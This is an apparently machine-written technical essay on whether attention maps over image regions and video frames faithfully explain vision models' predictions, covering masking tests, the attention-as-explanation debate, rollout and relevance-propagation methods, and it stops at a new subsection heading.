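# Spatial and Temporal Attention as Explanations of Vision Models

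## Attention over image regions and over video frames, and the claim that it explains

Attention in a neural network combines many vectors into one. The network scores each vector, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and computes the weighted sum. In a vision model, the vectors often represent places in an image or moments in a video, so anyone with access to the model can display the weights as a heatmap over the image (spatial attention) or a curve along the timeline (temporal attention). Researchers have published such visualizations since at least 2015, usually suggesting that they show why the model gave its output. This claim is separate from the claim that attention makes a model more accurate, and much of the confusion on the subject comes from conflating the two.

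The term "attention" comes from psychology. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, describes human attention as the flexible control of limited resources, and spatial attention as moving the eyes to a place or favouring that place without moving them. *When temporal attention interacts with expectation* (Duyar, Ren and Carrasco, 2024) describes temporal attention as voluntarily favouring a particular moment, which differs from expecting something to happen then. In a neural network, attention is a weighted sum over material the network has already encoded. Lindsay finds that the self-attention in today's models has less in common with biological attention than earlier designs did.

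### How a model computes the weights

The most common design today is the transformer, which handles an image as a list of vectors. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches. For example, a 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. The model flattens the pixel values of each patch into a list, multiplies the list by a learned matrix, and adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The resulting vector, called a token, represents the patch from then on. In *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?*, Bertasius, Wang and Torresani (2021) applied this method to video by cutting up every frame in the same way.

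Each token then yields three further vectors, each through its own learned matrix: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The comparison of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key sets how much of token $j$'s value flows into token $i$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad s_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $s_i$ is the weighted sum, and $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The fraction is the softmax function. For example, it turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

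A transformer does this many times. Each layer has several "heads", parallel copies with their own matrices, and each head computes its own weights. The model joins the heads' sums, adds the result to what the token already held, runs it through a further small network and passes the output to the next layer, which repeats the process. *When, Where, and Why* (Kataria, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses InternVideo2.5, a video-language model whose image encoder has 24 layers of 16 heads and whose language part has 32 layers of 32 heads. Each image token therefore has 384 sets of weights in the encoder, and each token in the language part has another 1,024.

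So drawing a picture of a model's attention always involves choosing which weights to show. For a classifier, one usually starts with the classification token, an extra token that belongs to no patch and that the model uses to predict the class. One takes this token's weights over the 196 patches in some layer, averages the heads or picks one, arranges the numbers in a 14-by-14 grid and stretches the grid over the image. If the vectors in the sum stand for whole frames, the same formula gives one number per frame, which can be plotted as a bar chart or curve instead of a heatmap. Whether the weights describe space or time depends only on what the designer has the vectors represent.

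### The early forms

Attention over images is older than the transformer. Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, built a system that writes captions. A convolutional network, the standard image model of the day, turned the picture into a 14-by-14 grid of 196 vectors, and a recurrent network wrote the caption one word at a time. Before each word, a small network scored every grid cell from the cell's own vector $a_i$ and the recurrent network's state $h_{t-1}$, which carries the words written so far. A softmax turned the 196 scores into weights $\alpha_{ti}$, and the sum $\sum_i \alpha_{ti} a_i$ fed into the choice of the next word. Each word thus has its own heatmap. (A "hard" variant treats the weights as probabilities, draws one cell at random and passes on only that cell.)

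Two details of this system affect how far its pictures can be trusted. Xu and colleagues drew them by enlarging the grid sixteenfold and smoothing it with a Gaussian filter, so the soft glow around an object comes partly from the drawing method. They also note that neighbouring cells respond to heavily overlapping areas of the image. The second detail is that they trained the model with a penalty that pushes each cell's total weight over the caption towards one. The penalty improved the captions, but it also encourages the model to attend to every part of the image at some point, whether or not a word in the caption relates to it.

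In the same year Yao, Torabi and colleagues (2015), in *Describing Videos by Exploiting Temporal Structure*, turned the mechanism from space to time. They took 26 evenly spaced frames from the first 240 of each video and had the caption writer weight the frames afresh before every word:

$$e_i^{(t)} = w^\top \tanh(W_a h_{t-1} + U_a v_i + b_a), \qquad \alpha_i^{(t)} = \frac{\exp e_i^{(t)}}{\sum_j \exp e_j^{(t)}}$$

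where $v_i$ is the vector for frame $i$ and the other letters are learned parameters. Earlier systems had simply averaged the frames. On a set of 1,970 YouTube clips the change raised BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human captions, from 0.387 to 0.403. With added motion features the rise was larger, from 0.388 to 0.419. On a harder set of clips from films, temporal attention alone left BLEU at 0.003 and slightly lowered METEOR, a related measure, though it did make the model better at predicting the words of the reference captions. Yao and colleagues printed the weights as bars under sample frames. When the word "road" was due, the tallest bar stood under a frame in which the road was plain to see. In the full model, though, each frame's vector also contains motion features from a short run of frames around it, so a bar covers more than the still printed above it.

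A third design dropped the caption and kept the weighting. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Attention-based Temporal Weighted Convolutional Neural Network for Action Recognition*, wanted a single label per video, such as "pole vault". They divided each video into $N$ segments, usually four in training, and ran a convolutional network on a sample from each to get a feature vector $a_i$. Then:

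$$e_i = w_{att}^\top a_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp e_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp e_j}, \qquad A = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i a_i$$

The vector $w_{att}$ is learned once and used for all videos, and the network predicts the label from $A$. If every $w_i$ equals $1/N$, the method reduces to plain averaging. This is one of the simplest forms of temporal attention. The equations limit what a weight can mean, because the raw score $e_i$ depends only on the segment's own features, not on the label the network chooses. The other segments affect the weight only through the denominator. The network has three separate streams, for colour frames, for optical flow (the motion between frames) and for flow corrected for camera movement. Each stream computes its own weights, so one video has three temporal curves, which may differ.

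### Joint and divided attention in video transformers

Video transformers handle space and time in one network, and Bertasius and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. Their standard clip has 8 frames of 196 patches each, which gives 1,568 patch tokens. In joint space-time attention, the model compares each token's query with the keys of all 1,568 tokens and applies one softmax to the results. Because the weights form a single distribution, a reader can add them up within each frame to get a frame weight, or keep them separate to see where in the frame they fall.

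Divided space-time attention has two steps in each block. The model first compares each token with the tokens at the same position in each of the 8 frames. It updates the token with the result, computes new queries, keys and values, and then compares the token with the 196 patches of its own frame. This leaves 204 weights to read per token, in two separate sets, instead of the 1,568 in joint attention. (Counting the classification token, which takes part in both steps, the totals are 206 and 1,569.) The purpose of the split was to save computing resources, as joint attention ran out of graphics memory at 32 frames, or at a frame size of 448 pixels.

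| Scheme | Patch weights per token | Accuracy, Kinetics-400 | Accuracy, Something-Something-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space only | 196 | 76.9% | 36.6% |
| Joint | 1,568 | 77.4% | 58.5% |
| Divided | 8 + 196 | 78.0% | 59.5% |

Divided attention is harder to interpret than its separate temporal and spatial weights suggest. Each position in the picture has its own 8 temporal weights, so producing a single curve over the frames requires averaging across 196 positions or using a similar shortcut. The spatial weights add up to one within every frame, even one in which nothing relevant happens, so comparing the brightness of two frames' heatmaps does not reveal which frame mattered more. Because the temporal step comes first, a patch highlighted in the fifth frame already contains information from the same position in the other seven.

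The table also shows that attention across frames can matter very little. Without it, the model scored 1.1 points lower on Kinetics-400 and 22.9 points lower on Something-Something-V2, where telling the actions apart takes more temporal reasoning. A temporal curve over a Kinetics clip may therefore look sensible but describe a part of the network that barely affects the score.

### The claim and its first support

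Researchers have claimed from the start that attention modules both improve a model and give explanations that people can interpret. Xu and colleagues wrote that drawing the attention weights adds "an extra layer of interpretability" to the output. They supported this with examples in which the bright area of the heatmap matched the word, and with incorrect captions, such as one about a woman holding a clock, where the heatmap suggests what misled the model. Bertasius and colleagues visualized their video transformer with attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much information from each patch reaches the output. The pictures highlighted the hand when it was visible and only the object when it was not, so the researchers concluded that the model learns to attend to the relevant regions.

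The study by Zang and colleagues is the best one to examine closely because it reports accuracy as well as pictures. They tested on UCF-101, a collection of 13,320 short clips in 101 action classes. On the first of its standard splits, with two streams combined, averaging the segments gave 93.4% accuracy and weighting them by attention gave 94.6%. *Action Recognition by an Attention-Aware Temporal Weighted Convolutional Neural Network*, the longer journal version by Wang, Zang and colleagues (2018), reports 92.5% and 93.8% for the same comparison, so attention gains a little over one point in both versions.

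This gain is a fair reason to use the module, but it is weak evidence that the weights explain the predictions. Averaging gives every segment the same weight and still labels more than nine in ten clips correctly, so the network did not need unequal weights for most of these clips. The gain also shows only that the weights help on average, not whether the top-weighted frame in a given video affected the prediction.

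The pictures come from four videos: parallel bars, basketball, a clean and jerk, and a pole vault. For each video, the two papers show the four frames with the highest weights and the four with the lowest. On the parallel bars, for example, the high-weight frames show the athlete on the bars, and the low-weight frames show the athlete standing on the ground. The weights look right in all four videos, but the pictures don't show the reason for them. In the pole vault, the lowest weights fall on the run-up. Wang and colleagues remark that those frames are badly blurred because the camera was panning, and also that a run-up matters less for recognising a vault. Either could explain the low weights. Testing whether the weighted frames drove the output would require removing them and running the network again, which neither paper reports doing.

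Researchers have continued to treat attention as an explanation in models that came after these. *Understanding Cell Fate Decisions with Temporal Attention* (2026) uses the weights in a network's last attention layer as a proxy for temporal importance and selects the top tenth of frames in each sequence for study. *Drop the Details, Get the Gist* (2026), a paper on video recognition, calls it common practice to draw attention maps for transformers to reveal what particular frames or patches contribute. The more cautious *Concepts in Motion* (2025) presents a video classifier with temporal attention maps but warns that a peak alone is not decisive visual evidence; it shows which moments the model used to update one of its internal channels. By then, researchers on language models had been arguing for years over whether attention counts as explanation at all.

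### Attention maps are not saliency maps

Part of the trouble is that attention maps and saliency maps are easily confused. An attention map shows attention weights, which the model computes and uses to produce its output. A saliency map shows the importance of different parts of the input, which an analyst computes by some other method, so even a network with no attention layers can have one. Grad-CAM, the best-known example, uses gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an internal value changed slightly. Other methods pass relevance backwards from the output through the layers, or hide parts of the input and measure how the output changes.

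Many papers use "attention" for both attention weights and the output of methods such as Grad-CAM. *Drop the Details, Get the Gist* describes Grad-CAM and related methods as ways to find where a model "attended". *Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions* (2016) cites a paper whose title calls its backward-propagation method "Top-down Neural Attention". "Saliency map" also has an older meaning. Lindsay uses it for a map of the regions likely to catch a person's eye, computed from features such as edges and colour without a trained classifier. The distinction between attention weights and Grad-CAM matters because evidence for or against one is not evidence about the other.

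### Faithfulness, plausibility and the masking test

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out the two standards that most later work uses. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. In practice, a faithful explanation shows what the output depends on. An explanation can have either quality without the other. The four UCF-101 videos and the captioning heatmaps are evidence of plausibility, and Xu and colleagues report plausibility directly when they say that their model's alignments match human intuition very strongly.

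Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject the idea that some models are interpretable by construction, which people had assumed of attention. They treat it as a claim that needs the same testing as any other.

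The usual way to test a heatmap is a masking test, which checks whether hiding the regions marked as most important changes the model's output most. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) uses a typical version for still images. It ranks the 196 patches by importance, blanks them one at a time from the top of the ranking, and records the model's score after each step. Then it starts again with the full image and works up from the bottom. If the ranking is faithful, the score should drop sharply early in the first run and stay high until late in the second, so the measure is the difference between the areas under the two curves. *GLIMPSE* (2025) pairs deletion with insertion, which starts with a blurred image and restores the top-ranked patches to see how fast the model's confidence returns. For video, the tester can hide frames, regions or both.

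The test needs a control because hiding almost anything may change a model's prediction. Kataria and colleagues include one in their definition, by which an explanation is faithful if disturbing the evidence it picks out changes the prediction more than disturbing randomly chosen evidence does. The early papers on temporal attention did not try to meet even this weak standard.

A masking test can also mislead. The masked region has to be filled with something, and a black or grey square is itself an unusual input for the model. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) scored a range of explanation methods on a vision transformer with nine different fillings, over 6,000 explanations in all, and found that deletion results depended too much on the filling to be reliable. Insertion results were somewhat more reliable. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the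 broader point that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and different proxies can give different results. For similar reasons, Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier urged researchers to ask how faithful a method is, for which model and on which inputs, rather than treat faithfulness as a yes-or-no question.

Tests that erase the input piece by piece assume that each piece contributes independently of the rest. This is rarely true of neighbouring video frames, because they show nearly the same thing. If a test hides only the frame in which the ball leaves the player's hands, the next frame may supply all the information the model needs, so the score may not change even if the model was relying on that moment. A fair test of a temporal explanation probably has to hide whole stretches of video and compare the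 effect with that of hiding random stretches of the same length.

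## What an attention weight can tell you, from the arithmetic

An attention weight is easiest to interpret when a network has one attention layer and a simple classifier after it. The video network of Zang and colleagues, which pools separately encoded segments with one set of weights, comes close to this. Suppose the classifier is linear, so that it holds one vector $c$ per class and computes the class score $S$ as the dot product of $c$ with the pooled vector. The score then splits exactly into one term per frame:

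$$S = c \cdot \sum_i w_i a_i = \sum_i w_i\, s_i, \qquad s_i = c \cdot a_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the attention weight of frame $i$, $a_i$ is the frame's vector, and $s_i$ is the score the classifier would give that frame alone. The frame contributes $w_i s_i$ to the class score, but a temporal attention curve plots only $w_i$.

For the class "basketball", an example clip has three frames. One shows a player dribbling, one shows the ball leaving the player's hands, and one shows the crowd.

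| Frame | Weight | Frame score | Contribution | Class score without the frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dribble | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.25 |
| Shot | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Crowd | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 | 1.00 |

The contributions add up to a class score of 0.80. The attention curve peaks at the dribble, but three quarters of the score comes from the shot. The weights also don't show that the crowd frame lowers the score, since a softmax only produces positive numbers. The weights are the same for every class; to score "volleyball", the network uses a different $c$ and gets different contributions from the same curve.

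The last column shows what happens when someone removes a frame and the softmax spreads its weight over the other two. Removing the dribble, the most attended frame, raises the score from 0.80 to 1.25. Removing the shot lowers it to about 0.29. In general the change is

$$S_{\text{without } i} - S = \frac{w_i\,(S - s_i)}{1 - w_i}$$

so removing a frame lowers the score only if the frame scores above the weighted average. The dribble contributes a positive 0.30, but it also takes up 60% of the weight, and most of that would otherwise go to the shot. An exact contribution and a removal test can therefore disagree about the same frame without either being wrong.

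The weights can rank the frames' contributions correctly, such as when frames with higher weights also have higher positive scores. This is guaranteed only when every frame has the same positive score. But then the weighted average equals that score whatever the weights are, so removing any one frame doesn't change the average.

The same arithmetic applies to spatial attention. Suppose the three vectors represent regions of a photograph (grass, dog and fence) instead of moments, with the same numbers for the class "dog". The heatmap is then brightest on the grass, although the dog contributes most of the score. When a model uses both spatial and temporal attention, a region's contribution is the frame's weight times the region's weight times the region's score. A region with weight 0.9 in a frame with weight 0.1 has a combined weight of 0.09, which is less than the 0.12 for a region with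 weight 0.2 in a frame with weight 0.6.

Nguyen-Thai, Le and colleagues (2021), in *A Spatio-temporal Attention-based Model for Infant Movement Assessment from Videos*, derived this product for a real model. Their network tracks 18 points on an infant's body and looks for the small "fidgety" movements whose absence strongly predicts cerebral palsy. One set of weights covers the body points within each short clip, and another covers the clips. After writing out the exact contribution, they dropped the classifier's part of it, arguing that all infants share the same classifier vector, and plotted the product of the two weights. The argument fails because the classifier's score for a body point also depends on that point's features, which differ from clip to clip. They could have plotted the full product just as easily. Attention did help the model, raising the area under the ROC curve (0.5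 is chance, 1 is perfect) from 0.770 to 0.819. The evidence supporting the plot comes from one healthy infant, for whom the high weights largely matched an expert's marks.

### The dispute over attention in text models

In 2019, language researchers debated whether attention explains the predictions of the same kind of network. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models that pool word vectors with one attention layer and then predict a label or an answer. They held that attention explains a prediction only if the highly weighted words are responsible for it. They reasoned that the weights should then agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that different weights should lead to a different prediction.

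They ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they left the word out. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Their main encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so each word's vector can carry information from any other word. Attention and gradients agreed at about 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey. When they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, agreement rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. They guessed that the BiLSTM had blended the words before attention weighted them. If so, a high weight on "waste" applies to a vector that may also hold a lot of information from other words.

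To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace froze the rest of the network and changed the attention weights. They shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the output, which was often tiny even when one word had held most of the weight. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, they found nearly opposite weights within this limit. In one negative film review, the substitute weights emphasised "was" instead of "waste". The exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes, where a few words are enough to identify a positive case and moving the weight off them did change the prediction.

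The basketball clip shows how easy such a search can be. Weights of 0, 0.6 and 0.4 also give a class score of exactly 0.80, though the dribble's weight has dropped from the highest to zero. The three weights have to satisfy only two equations, so there is a line of solutions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, raised two main objections to Jain and Wallace's argument. The first was that alternative weights with the same output are bound to exist, because the model reduces an average film review of 179 tokens to one number. In their view, attention offers one explanation among possible others, and finding another does not refute it. The second objection was that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately from the network that computes them. Nobody had shown that a trained model would ever produce the substitute weights, let alone for every text at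 once.

They accepted the finding on weak correlation and ran four tests of their own on text classifiers:

- They replaced the learned weights with equal ones and retrained. On news articles the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, went from 0.964 to 0.960, and on diabetes from 0.775 to 0.706. They dropped the two news datasets on the principle that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".
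- They retrained the same model from eight random starting points, to see how far the weights vary anyway. For short film-review sentences the weights were stable. For negative diabetes cases they varied a lot, which makes the substitute weights there less impressive.
- They gave the learned weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its context. On diabetes it scored 0.753 with these weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights.
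- They trained a whole second model to match the first one's predictions while moving its weights as far away as possible.

That last test partly supported Jain and Wallace, because the second model could match the original's predictions with clearly different weights, though these were less extreme than the ones the text-by-text search had found. But the simpler network did badly with the second model's weights (0.700 on film reviews, against 0.905 with the original ones), which suggests that the original weights had captured real information about which words matter. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) later reported that the same training failed to produce different weights on question answering and inference tasks.

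The two sides disagreed less about the data than about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace required an explanation to identify what was responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter allowed that a plausible account can also be an explanation, though only a test with people could then determine its value. They agreed with Jain and Wallace that anyone looking for the one faithful account should take the substitute weights seriously.

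The arithmetic applies unchanged to vision, since a pooled score leaves the same freedom whether the vectors come from words, patches or frames. The correlations don't carry over, because neither paper tested images, video or transformers. The effect of the encoder seems likely to transfer. A network that encodes video segments separately resembles the word-by-word encoder, for which attention and gradients agreed fairly well, while a video transformer resembles the BiLSTM. The equal-weights test also applies directly, and it suggests that the UCF-101 results of Zang and colleagues are a poor test case for attention as explanation, because plain averaging did almost as well.

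### What goes wrong in a deep transformer

A transformer repeats the weighted sum in every layer and surrounds it with other operations. Leaving out normalisation, one layer changes token $i$ as follows:

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_h W_h \sum_j \alpha^{h}_{ij} v^{h}_j, \qquad x_i'' = x_i' + \text{MLP}(x_i')$$

where $h$ runs over the heads, $W_h$ is the matrix that feeds head $h$'s sum back into the token, and MLP is the small network that processes each token after attention. The heatmap shows some of the $\alpha$ values. Everything else in the two equations also affects the output.

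After one layer, the value $v_j$ combines information from patch $j$ with whatever token $j$ collected from other patches and, in a video model, from other frames. Experiments that cut attention links in video-language models have measured this mixing. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, show how it affects the weights in a small six-layer text transformer trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, ranked the words by how much this hurt the prediction, and compared that ranking with the one given by the attention weights. The two rankings correlated at 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second, −0.11 in the third, and 0.29 in the last, which is the layer people most often draw.

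The term $x_i$ on its own is the residual connection, which carries a token's old content past the attention step. If $x_i$ is long and the attention sum is short, even very uneven weights change the token little. The MLP then transforms the result without using any attention weights. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that language models store factual knowledge in their MLPs, outside the attention layers.

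Averaging attention across heads can produce a map that matches none of them. If one head puts 0.9 of its weight on a face and another puts 0.9 on a hand, the average has two moderate spots. Averaging also treats the heads as equally influential, though the matrices $W_h$ may amplify one and nearly cancel another. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) keeps the heads separate by multiplying the matrices of head 1 through all layers, then those of head 2, and so on, and keeps only the unusually high values. In a masking test on photographs of Mexican buildings, deletion scores improved slightly, from 0.345 to 0.323 (lower is better). But the procedure assumes that head 1 in one layer corresponds to head 1 in the next, and the two have no special connection because the model combines all the heads' outputs between layers.

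The last problem comes from the softmax. A head's weights must sum to one for every token, so the head can't simply add nothing when no patch holds anything useful to that token. Spreading the weight evenly over 196 patches still adds the average of their values. The head can come close to adding nothing only by placing nearly all the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Training can therefore favor attention sinks, tokens that draw a lot of weight whatever the input shows, and researchers have measured them in both image and video models. In the basketball clip, a sink would be a frame with a weight of 0.8 and a frame score of 0. It would dominate the curve but contribute nothing itself, while leaving only 0.2 of the weight for the other frames and so shrinking their contributions.

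### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to deal with the mixing and the residual connections. It starts from a simplified transformer layer in which the value of each token is just the token itself, the heads are averaged into one matrix $A$, and there is no MLP. Stacking the tokens as the rows of a matrix $X$, the layer becomes

$$X^{(l)} = X^{(l-1)} + A^{(l)} X^{(l-1)} = (I + A^{(l)})\, X^{(l-1)}$$

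The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection. Each row of $I + A$ adds up to two, so rollout halves it and then multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2} I + \tfrac{1}{2} A^{(l)}, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

The heatmap is the classification token's row of $R$, arranged as a grid. Many paths through the layers connect the output token to each patch. To compute a patch's entry, rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the products.

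A model with two layers, a classification token and two patches is enough to see the effect. Suppose the classification token gives patch 1 a weight of 0.6, and itself and patch 2 weights of 0.2 each, in both layers. In the first layer, both patches give 0.6 to patch 2 and 0.2 to each of the other tokens. Judged by the last layer, patch 1 is three times as important as patch 2. After halving and adding the residual, three routes lead to patch 2:

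- through the classification token, 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06
- through patch 1, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
- through patch 2 itself, 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

Patch 1 gets 0.37 in total and patch 2 gets 0.23, so the ratio between them falls from 3 to about 1.6. The largest share of patch 2's total came through patch 1, which already contained some information from patch 2.

Rollout's factor of one half assumes that attention always replaces half of a token's content, whatever the lengths of the two vectors. Rollout also counts all heads equally and ignores the MLP and normalisation. Above all, it ignores the value vectors. In a network with a single attention layer, rollout ranks the frames exactly as the raw weights do, so it would still put the dribble above the shot. It also gives the same map for every class. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), a mathematical study, treats rollout as a description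 of propagation through attention, not of how the model's internal vectors actually change.

In the last layer of the singular-or-plural model, rollout correlated with the damage from blanking out words at 0.71, against 0.29 for the raw weights. But on a larger text model trained to judge sentiment, Abnar and Zuidema found that both barely correlated with gradients, at 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) still uses rollout for a vision transformer because it follows attention through all the layers and accounts for the residual connections.

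The language part of a video-language model usually lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which tends to inflate the total weight on early tokens. If four tokens each spread their weight evenly under this rule, the first receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08 in total, and the last receives 0.25. If the tokens are video frames in order, the opening frames look important whatever they show. Abnar and Zuidema noted this problem for text, and they advise correcting for how many tokens can attend to each position before applying rollout to such a model.

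### Divided attention has no single curve over the frames

Rollout at least gives a single map, whereas divided space-time attention gives each position in the picture its own temporal weights. For a clip of 8 frames, these weights form an 8-by-8 matrix whose rows are the frames receiving information and whose columns are the frames supplying it. One head in one layer has 196 of these matrices, one per position, for a total of 12,544 weights.

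Averaging the weights over positions can hide a large weight that a viewer would want to see. Suppose the token at the only position where the ball appears gives 0.9 of its weight to frame 5, while the weights at the other 195 positions are even, at 0.125 per frame. The average weight of frame 5 is then about 0.129, so the curve of average weight across frames looks flat.

One can do better by combining the temporal step with the spatial step that follows it. Write $\tau^{p}_{t,u}$ for the weight that position $p$ in frame $t$ gives to the same position in frame $u$, and $\sigma^{t}_{q,p}$ for the weight that position $q$ gives to position $p$ within frame $t$. With heads averaged and residuals, values and the MLP ignored, the weight that reaches frame $u$ from the token at position $q$ in frame $t$ is

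$$F_{q,t}(u) = \sum_p \sigma^{t}_{q,p}\, \tau^{p}_{t,u}$$

This averages the temporal curves, weighting each by the spatial weight of its position. If the token gives 0.7 of its spatial weight to the ball's position and 0.3 to the background, frame 5 gets 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.125, or about 0.67. The same attention weights can therefore give frame 5 either 0.13 or 0.67, depending on how the analyst averages them. The 0.67 is also specific to one receiving token in one layer, and another token would have a different curve. Anyone who shows a single temporal curve for a divided-attention model needs to say how they produced it.

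### Repairs with gradients and relevance

The missing factor in the basketball example was the frame score, which a gradient can recover. With the other weights held fixed, the class score changes with the weight on frame $i$ at the rate $\partial S / \partial w_i = s_i$. Multiplying the weight by this gradient gives $w_i s_i$, the frame's exact contribution to the score for a particular class, with the right sign. In a deep network the gradient is only a local approximation, but it accounts for the values, the MLPs and the classifier, which rollout leaves out.

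Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combined gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the score of one class and passes it backwards, dividing each unit's share among its inputs so that the total stays the same. The contributions 0.30, 0.60 and −0.10, which add up to 0.80, are a one-step version of this. For each layer, Chefer and colleagues multiply the gradient of every attention weight by its relevance, keep the positive part, average the heads and add the identity matrix. Then they multiply the layers together as in rollout:

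$$\bar{A}^{(l)} = I + \text{mean}_h \big(\nabla A^{(l)} \odot R^{(l)}\big)^{+}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, $R^{(l)}$ holds the relevance of each attention weight, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero.

They tested the maps on a standard vision transformer by masking pixels of ImageNet photographs from most to least important and tracking accuracy. The area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, was 24.0 for raw attention, 20.1 for rollout and 17.0 for their method. A version that used only the last layer's gradients and relevance scored 18.0, so most of the improvement over raw attention came from adding the class and the values to one layer. Multiplying through all the layers lowered the area by about another point. On photographs with two objects, their method also produced a different map for each class.

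Achtibat and colleagues object that multiplying a gradient by a relevance yields something like a squared relevance. The basketball clip supports their objection. If each frame's vector is a single number equal to its frame score, the method of Chefer and colleagues gives the dribble 0.09, the shot 0.75 and the crowd 0.06. The shot correctly ranks first, but the crowd frame, which counted against the class, gets a positive value because two negative factors are multiplied. In a later method, Chefer and colleagues dropped the relevance and multiplied the attention weight by its gradient. This gives the dribble 0.30 and the shot 0.60 but sets the crowd to zero, so the result still doesn't show evidence against the class.

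AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, keeps the signs and works out separate rules for the parts of a transformer that ordinary LRP handles badly. Where the model multiplies attention weights by values, half the relevance goes to the weights and half to the values. The half that goes to the weights must then pass back through the softmax to the raw scores $x_i$ that produced them:

$$R_i^{\text{raw}} = x_i \Big( R_i - w_i \sum_j R_j \Big)$$

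If the incoming relevance is half of each contribution, the part in brackets is −0.09 for the dribble, 0.18 for the shot and −0.09 for the crowd. These signs match the removal test, in which the class score falls without the shot and rises without either of the others. The rule thus accounts for the competition for weight, which a plain contribution leaves out. One weakness is that adding the same constant to all the raw scores changes the relevance but not the attention weights.

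These methods are harder to apply than rollout, and often can't be applied at all. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested seven transformer variants in *Does Explainability Transfer?* and could compute both rollout and AttnLRP only for the plain vision transformer. The others use forms of attention for which AttnLRP has no specific rules, and they lack the classification token that rollout needs. On the plain model, AttnLRP's brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object in 83% of images, against 64% for rollout and 61% for a random point. In masking tests by Ayyar and colleagues, AttnLRP did better than rollout when they deleted the important patches, but far worse when they restored those patches to a blurred image. According to *Revisiting LRP*, existing LRP methods for transformers ignore the vectors that encode a token's position, so some of the relevance is lost. This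 may matter for video transformers, where those vectors carry the order of the frames.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a study of breast MRI scans, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) removed each map's highest-ranked patches from the model's attention computation and measured the drop in confidence. Lower scores are better, and a random ranking scored 0.512. The last layer's attention scored 0.407, rollout 0.413 and gradient-weighted rollout 0.336. When they averaged the gradient-weighted maps over all the classes, using absolute gradients, the score rose to 0.409. Almost all of the advantage of gradient weighting therefore came from information about which class a patch affected and whether it counted for or against that class. An attention weight contains neither piece of information. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, so the size of the effect may differ in a stronger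 model.

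## Testing maps over image regions by masking and by correctness

People draw at least three conclusions from a heatmap, and each needs its own test. For example, a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in text, is given a photo of a dog and asked whether the dog is wearing a collar. Its attention map is bright over the dog. A viewer may conclude that this part of the image affected the answer, which a tester can check by hiding the dog and asking again. A viewer may also conclude that the brightest patches affected the answer most and the darkest ones least, which requires testing the whole ranking of patches. Many viewers will go further and conclude that the model found what it needed, so its answer is probably right. Masking can't test this last conclusion, which requires comparing the maps behind right and wrong answers across a large set of questions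 with known answers.

### Sharp attention and correct answers

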